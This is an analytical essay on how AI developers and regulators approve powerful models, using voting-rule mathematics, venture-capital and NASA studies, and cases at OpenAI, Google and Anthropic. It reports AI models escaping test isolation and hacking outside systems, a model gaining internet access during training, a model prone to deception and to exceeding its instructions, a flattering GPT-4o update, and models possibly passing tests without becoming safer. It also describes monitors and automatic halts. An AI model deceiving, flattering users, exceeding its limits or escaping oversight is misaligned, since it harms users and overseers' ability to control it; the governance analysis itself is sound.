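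Suppose five reviewers each specialize in one danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or deception. A disastrous model has one flaw, which the relevant specialist misses 20% of the time. The other four see nothing wrong in their own fields, and each approves the model 90% of the time, the same rate at which each of the five approves a safe model.

| Approvals needed from five specialists | Safe models approved | Disastrous models approved |
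|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Four | 91.9% | 71.4% |
| Five | 59.0% | 13.1% |

The earlier committee of five, which required four approvals, passed only 0.7% of unsafe models because every member was equally likely to notice the danger. With specialists, the same rule passes 71% of disastrous models. Requiring unanimity stops many more of these but rejects two in five safe models. A compromise is to let specialists block a model only for a severe danger in their own field. If each specialist wrongly reported such a danger in 2% of models and caught four-fifths of the real ones, 90% of safe models and 18% of disastrous ones would pass. Like one company's unusual test, this veto would bind other companies only if they adopted it or a regulator required it.

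Malenko and colleagues add that letting one partner decide works only if the partners have similar goals, because otherwise some will push through pet projects. They suggest this is one reason large companies seldom use the rule to choose research projects. AI developers would have the same problem if a division's leaders gained status or money from releasing their own model. A specialist with a veto could also abuse it, for example by holding up a rival team.

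Partners may also become stricter when nobody can overrule them. Piezunka and Schilke report in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson lowered its threshold to one vote because it wanted to make more investments and promising startups had often received too few votes. But its partners became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the intended effect. Piezunka and Schilke found a similar response in experiments, although in the earlier laboratory study with pictures of circles, people in a polyarchy did not raise their cut-offs.

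This somewhat supports the idea that independent reviewers are more careful when their decision is final. But the partners worked for one firm and shared its losses. Competing AI companies would have less reason to be so careful, because outsiders bear much of the harm from an unsafe model.

### A test at a startup accelerator

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, compared the two voting rules using records from a large US startup accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and training. Judges scored each applicant separately, and the accelerator accepted those with the highest average scores after two rounds of interviews. It had kept every score, so Fitzgerald and Ray could work out which startups it would have accepted using each applicant's highest single score instead.

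The two rules disagreed about 111 startups. The accelerator had accepted 48 of them because of their high averages, and it had rejected 63 that at least one judge scored very highly. The startups with high averages were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business, but their later valuations, where available, were about a third lower. This is roughly what the theory of outliers predicts, although the difference in valuations is only weakly significant and is based on 79 companies.

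The accelerator's help, rather than better selection, may also explain some of the difference in survival. Each startup it accepted got $150,000 to $200,000 and 12 weeks of training, and those it rejected got neither. This help can't easily explain why the rejected startups later had higher valuations.

For AI, the survival result matters more than the valuations, because a developer that feared disaster would give up a few outstanding models to avoid more of the bad ones. Averaging several opinions seems to have that effect. But the accelerator's failures were ordinary ones that several judges could foresee, unlike a hidden flaw that only one specialist would notice.

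The records also show how strict a unanimous rule would have been. A typical applicant had nine judges, who often disagreed even though they had read the same application. If the accelerator had used each applicant's lowest score for its first selection, almost half of the 120 startups it eventually accepted might not have reached an interview. In practice, giving each reviewer a veto can therefore exclude many good projects.

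Talking to each other seems to have made the judges fairer. When they scored applications alone, they gave 8–11% higher scores to startups with a founder of their own gender, ethnicity or university. This bias disappeared after group interviews and discussion. The startups that the accelerator picked after discussion were also 14 percentage points less likely to fail than those it would have picked from the solo scores. But this comparison too is between startups that received its help and startups that didn't, and the judges had also learned more about the applicants by then.

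The accelerator kept independent opinions and still got this benefit, because its judges submitted private scores before the interviews and new scores after talking. An AI company could easily do the same with its reviewers.

### Reviewers who favor their own ideas

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers have no stake in a project, but in practice the people who created it often help decide whether it goes ahead. Keum and See (2017), in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, studied this with data from the fashion industry and a laboratory experiment. They define hierarchy as how much managerial oversight people need to do their jobs, which isn't quite the same as a chain of approvals. More hierarchy made people worse at producing ideas, but it could make them better at choosing among ideas by reducing their tendency to favor their own.

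A second reviewer is more valuable if the first one is biased. Suppose the team that built a model would pass 40% of its own unsafe models, while an outside reviewer would pass 20%. Of 20 unsafe models, the team would pass 8, and the outside reviewer would then pass 1.6 of those. The outside reviewer would stop 6.4 unsafe models, twice as many as if the team judged as well as the reviewer.

Separate companies can get this benefit by having someone other than its builders approve each model. A merged project wouldn't get it automatically, because its senior managers might be just as attached to the project's main model as the team that built it. A manager at a large company with several models in development may find it easier to be impartial about any one of them.

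The result on producing ideas is another reason for an AI project to be more permissive about small experiments than about its most powerful models. A fashion company also has good reason to be lenient about sketches, because a poor one costs almost nothing until the company manufactures the garment.

Keum and See also report that the wider evidence is inconsistent. A study of 57 drug companies found that centralized ones introduced more radical innovations, while a study of banking found the opposite. Across 83 studies of groups, hierarchy had a slightly negative effect on performance, but the effect depended a lot on the task. Hierarchy seems to help basketball teams, whose players must coordinate closely, and to hurt baseball teams, whose players act more independently. These studies are weak evidence about safety review because they measure general performance, not commission errors,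 but they make it unlikely that one structure is best for everything an AI project does.

### NASA and Challenger

Releasing a powerful AI model is more like launching a shuttle than buying a stock, because nobody can undo a wrong decision. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, developed a theory of organizational reliability that covers both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. The theory builds on the political scientist Martin Landau's argument that duplication can make public agencies more reliable. By the logic of hierarchies and polyarchies, an extra safety office prevents unsafe launches only if every launch needs its consent. If the office could instead clear a launch that another office had refused, unsafe launches would become more likely.

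The Challenger launch shows that the success of a chain of approvals also depends on who is in it. The engineers who warned about the cold had the most relevant evidence, but their managers could overrule them. Astronomy reports that, according to government inquiries, the decision followed NASA's procedures and nobody broke a rule or falsified a record. Adding another manager above the existing ones might have made little difference, but a veto for the engineers would probably have stopped the launch. In an AI project, the equivalent would be to require approval from the people who ran the tests.

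Other explanations have little to do with how many people had to approve. Jones argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that managers of the Moon program ended risk analysis because the estimated chance of a fatal accident was so alarming that they feared it would frighten the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a very high risk without knowing how high it was. If Jones is right, every later reviewer lacked an essential estimate of the risk, and adding reviewers wouldn't have supplied it.

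Slater and Pomeroy (2024), whose paper is also called *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, think that earlier accounts often relied too much on a single cause. They map how decisions passed between NASA and its contractors. Because this was one accident with many plausible causes, it is hard to say how much the approval structure contributed. The case helps show how a hierarchy can fail, but it is less useful for estimating failure rates.

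### Too few disasters to count

NASA also had little chance of learning its true risk from experience. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle's 25th mission. Even if every launch had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 29%. Similarly, an AI developer that had released two dozen powerful models without a catastrophe couldn't tell from that record whether its reviewers were careful or lucky.

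Comparing two approval rules takes even more data. In the earlier example, two layers of review passed 4% of unsafe models when the reviewers' errors were independent and 12% when they shared half of their judgments. A researcher would need about 180 unsafe models under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Csaszar could detect small effects because funds buy stocks often. No AI developer will knowingly produce hundreds of dangerous frontier models, but a developer could run the comparison on smaller models with deliberate flaws.

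Studying organizations that change their rules would also help, because it avoids comparing different people who chose different rules. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* does this with the US drug regulator's expert advisory committees, whose members switched in 2007 from voting in turn to voting at the same time. An AI company that changed its approval rule could keep records of its meetings and votes from before and after the change.

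The company could also copy the accelerator by keeping each reviewer's verdict on every model. It could then work out how many past decisions would have changed if one objection had been enough to stop a model, or one approval enough to release it. If reviewers had almost always agreed, changing the rule would have made little difference. If they had often disagreed, the company would know which models to examine again. It would still be hard to tell which objections had been right. A startup that one investor rejects can raise money elsewhere, so researchers can find out what became of it, but a model that nobody uses leaves little evidence of whether it was safe.

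## How AI models are approved now

The leading AI developers have several groups examine a powerful model before its release. In the formulas, a group counts as a layer only if the developer can't release the model without the group's consent. But many of the groups at these companies give advice that someone else may reject, or learn of a decision afterward.

### Who has the final say

OpenAI has published a fairly full account of its approval process. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In 2024 OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. The advisers therefore have no veto, and the committee must intervene to delay a release.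 A reviewer who must object to stop a release will stop fewer models than one whose consent is required, because any model the first reviewer doesn't examine goes ahead.

Suppose the advisers and the leadership each have the pass rates in the worked example. If both had to consent, they would approve 64.8 safe models and 0.8 unsafe ones. If the leadership overruled the advisers in half of the cases where they refused a model it wanted to approve, 68.4 safe models and 2.4 unsafe ones would be approved, and half of the second layer's reduction in unsafe approvals would be lost. If the leadership always overruled them, it would in effect be the only reviewer, and would approve 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones.

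The advisers do have the final say on whether OpenAI discloses a safety incident. Employees can propose disclosure, and the advisory group settles any disagreement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The rules on releases may change. Constantin reported in August that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

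At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A more senior body, the AGI Futures Council, includes members of Alphabet's board, but it only makes recommendations. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google can release a model with certain dangerous capabilities to the public only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework's governance section doesn't name this function or explain how it votes, so outsiders can't tell whether one objection can stop a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls that section thin and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

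The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, decide whether to go ahead with a model. They based their decision on a staff report about the model's capabilities. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members, but didn't need their consent. If the chief executive and the officer always had to agree, this was a short hierarchy. But both relied on the same report, so they would probably both have missed any danger that the staff had missed.

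The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It includes risk reports and provides for outside review of some of them. An outside review is a layer of approval only if the company has to wait for the reviewer's consent.

| Company | Who advises or reports | Who decides | Who oversees or is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board's safety committee |
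| Google DeepMind (2026) | AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions | Launch Review forum | Corporate governance bodies |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

A formal right to object also does little good if reviewers are afraid to use it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to its oversight bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they had before. The three deny being the source of a press leak and acknowledge that other accounts of the firings are circulating. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, OpenAI's reviewers could become more lenient without any change in its rules.

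### Training, staff use and release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the safeguards for each stage. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

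A model therefore faces one review before employees use it and a second before the public does. With the pass rates in the worked example, 4 of the 20 unsafe models would reach employees and 0.8 would reach the public. All 20 would already exist, because nobody can test a model until training has produced something to test, so a company with strict release reviews can still take a lot of risk earlier on.

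That risk is considerable. 日本時事新聞 reports that during the second stage a model can reach the internet, employees' messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. Models can harm outsiders even during the research stage. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

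OpenAI now wants a review during training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities make models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, its policy was to stop training or withhold a release if the evidence fell short. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so a model isn't approved if nobody can tell whether it is safe.

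The second review can also use evidence the first didn't have. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect its unsafe actions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, looks at the alerts monitors raised during staff use and has outsiders test its most capable models. Records of employees' ordinary work with a model are especially useful when the model may recognize when it is being tested.

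Google's framework is less demanding before release. If people could misuse a model, for example in a cyberattack, Google has to judge its safeguards adequate only before an external release. If the danger is that the model could speed up AI research or escape human control, Google must also make that judgment before high-risk internal use. Neither rule requires these safeguards during further development, although Google expects security measures to protect the model from theft. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models in its highest risk category, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model in that category in September 2026 because of its hacking ability.

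The legal documents also focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It covers released models, but covers internal use only in cases where a model might get around oversight.

Google also considers other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little danger if a similarly capable one with weaker safeguards is already public. Suppose five companies, each with two layers of review, have developed the same kind of unsafe model. The chance that at least one approves it is still 18.5%, but if the other four then follow, the average number of companies that release it rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The later releases do little extra harm if the first gave criminals everything they needed, but a lot if each company's model can cause a separate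 accident. Google acknowledges that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones, a problem that any polyarchy has.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to it reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

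OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. If the update had needed to pass every kind of review, the testers' doubts might have stopped it. Instead, the people in charge weighed those doubts against the favorable results, so the testers were advisers rather than a layer of approval.

The favorable results were also less independent than they looked, because the trial measured how users liked the model partly with the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used as a new reward in training. OpenAI thinks this reward probably made the model more agreeable. A model that had learned to please people to earn a thumbs-up would do well in a trial that counted them. The testers, who used a different kind of evidence, noticed that something seemed wrong.

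Some of the hands-on testers worried about the change in the model's tone, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release. The tests that could block one were mostly about users who wanted to do harm. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly used those tests to track progress.

OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. This brings the testers closer to having a veto. A veto would delay some good updates, though perhaps not many. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, if testers wrongly objected to one good update in ten, a veto would delay about one good update every two years.

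OpenAI also reversed the mistake quickly. The update reached all users on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about a day. For ordinary faults in a model that runs on a company's own servers, a lenient approval rule with fast withdrawal may do less harm than a strict one. But a few days are long enough for someone in a crisis to act on bad advice, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo that.

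The case also shows a gap in rules that depend on what a model can do. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small. Google, however, repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier argument that the model was safe. An update that made a model more flattering but no more capable might not trigger this assessment, although Google's other launch reviews could catch it.

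### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at hacking than its earlier ones. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

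The formulas cover only a yes-or-no decision, but here Anthropic approved one group of users in April and a much larger group in June, with different safeguards. This reduced the benefit lost through caution. If a safe model does one unit of good a month, as in the earlier example, a two-month delay loses 2 units, or 1.5 if the selected organizations get a quarter of the benefit in the meantime. With a loss that small, Anthropic could justify a delay even if it thought serious harm was fairly unlikely.

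It's hard to know whether the delay prevented anything. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If the danger was real, Anthropic may have prevented attacks that nobody can count. If it was exaggerated, many people who could have used the model to defend their systems waited unnecessarily. The uneventful launch of a model with safeguards wouldn't show whether the danger was real, because Anthropic didn't offer the April version to the public without them.

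The decision also bound only Anthropic, so a rival with a similar model could have released it in April. Anthropic's model was well ahead of the trend, which probably made such a release less likely. The restriction was therefore more useful than it would have been if several companies had reached the same point together.

### The pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training because of a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then added two independent layers of blocks.

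Here the mistaken approval was letting a run continue in an environment that people wrongly believed was sealed. No release review could have caught this. OpenAI's monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI's new Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that speed would have made little difference if people had still taken hours to give the order. More importantly, the system now pauses the work automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It also stops the output of frontier research models if the Control Room itself fails, so their runs can continue only while the monitoring system is working and has not triggered a pause.

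The pause also interrupted work that was probably safe. It lasted only eleven days, but three such pauses would take up about 9% of a year. OpenAI had already announced in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was postponing its largest planned training run. Monitoring also requires continuing extra computing, which Constantin puts at about 20%. In return, the company found and closed a gap that other models might have used. Nobody knows how many would have done so, or whether they would have caused damage.

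### Models that never reach the public

OpenAI also made a rare public rejection in September, when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company thought the model was not quite safe enough, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

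The evidence against the model seems strong, but outsiders can't tell whether releasing it would have done more harm than good. A rejection also doesn't prove that a company's reviewers are good at their job. A stricter company rejects more models, and a larger share of its rejections are mistakes. In the worked example, a third of the models that a single reviewer rejects are safe, compared with 44% for a two-layer hierarchy and 62% for a five-layer one.

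Outsiders also cannot estimate a company's pass rate from its public record. They can count the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released, but not the ones that staff abandoned early or changed after a bad test.

Rejection is also often temporary. By mid-November, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers normally respond to a rejection by working on the model and submitting it again, and the formulas don't account for this.

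A two-layer hierarchy rejects 19% of safe models the first time, but if developers can resubmit them and the reviewers judge afresh, it approves 96% within two attempts. Most omission errors then become delays. Repeated attempts also give unsafe models more chances of approval, as a polyarchy does. If the developer makes no meaningful changes, an unsafe model has a 4% chance of approval at each attempt and an 18.5% chance over five attempts, the same as if five companies made one attempt each.

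When a developer keeps resubmitting a rejected model until it passes, the risk of approving an unsafe model depends on how well the repairs work. If each round of repairs has a 50% chance of making an unsafe model safe, the chance that it eventually passes while still unsafe is 7.7%. If each round has only a 10% chance, that risk rises to 29%. Training the model on the tests it failed could increase the risk, since the model might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Keeping some tests secret from the people who do the repairs would help, as would requiring stronger evidence at each new attempt.

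### Outside testers and governments

The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders see more of how it decides. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that staff from four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Many safety researchers were disappointed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of giving outsiders the same access as employees, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive. Assessors who only inform the public or the company could make it harder for the leadership to ignore a warning, though they aren't a layer of approval.

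The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers apply to every company that sells in Europe, so they give the companies a common reviewer without requiring them to merge.

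However, a power to restrict a model after its release is weaker than a requirement for consent beforehand. Suppose a regulator recognizes 80% of unsafe models, and an unsafe model left in use does harm at a steady rate for two years. If companies needed the regulator's consent before release, 20% of the harm would remain. If the regulator instead removed the models it recognized as unsafe three months after release, 30% would remain. This difference is small, but it would be very large if a model could do most of its damage in the first few weeks, or if people had downloaded it before the regulator acted.

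The Commission's decisions also apply only in Europe. A company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere, or keep using it internally to build the next one. The Commission's authority over training is also uncertain. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's review applies mainly to the stage where companies already have the most reviews of their own.

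California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and it wants a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reports. Courts act even later than regulators, but a company's own reviewers can become stricter if they expect a lawsuit to make the company pay for more of the harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed American rules that would apply earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

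A government power to block training would add a layer of review at the stage where the companies' own approval rules are weakest. Suppose five companies each had two layers of review, and the government also reviewed every candidate model and passed 20% of the unsafe ones. The chance that at least one unsafe model went ahead would fall from 18.5% to 3.9%. But if half of the government's judgments repeated those of the companies' upper layers because it relied on the companies' own results, the chance would be 11.4%. This is a reason to want outside testers who gather their own evidence. The effect of the power would also depend on whether a company needed permission before it began, or could go ahead unless officials objected in time.

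The proposed wait would give reviewers more evidence, though it isn't itself a review. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery after three days of ordinary use, but such problems would take longer to appear in a model that only employees can use. The wait would also delay safe models. Three of these steps in a year would mean 180 to 270 days of waiting, and a foreign competitor wouldn't have to wait.

OpenAI also supports some outside review. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. With evaluation alone, the company would still decide whether to release a model.

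Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can pay for assessments and withstand long waits more easily than small ones. If the rules drove out smaller developers, there would be fewer projects even without a merger, and fewer companies to take up safe ideas that another had rejected.
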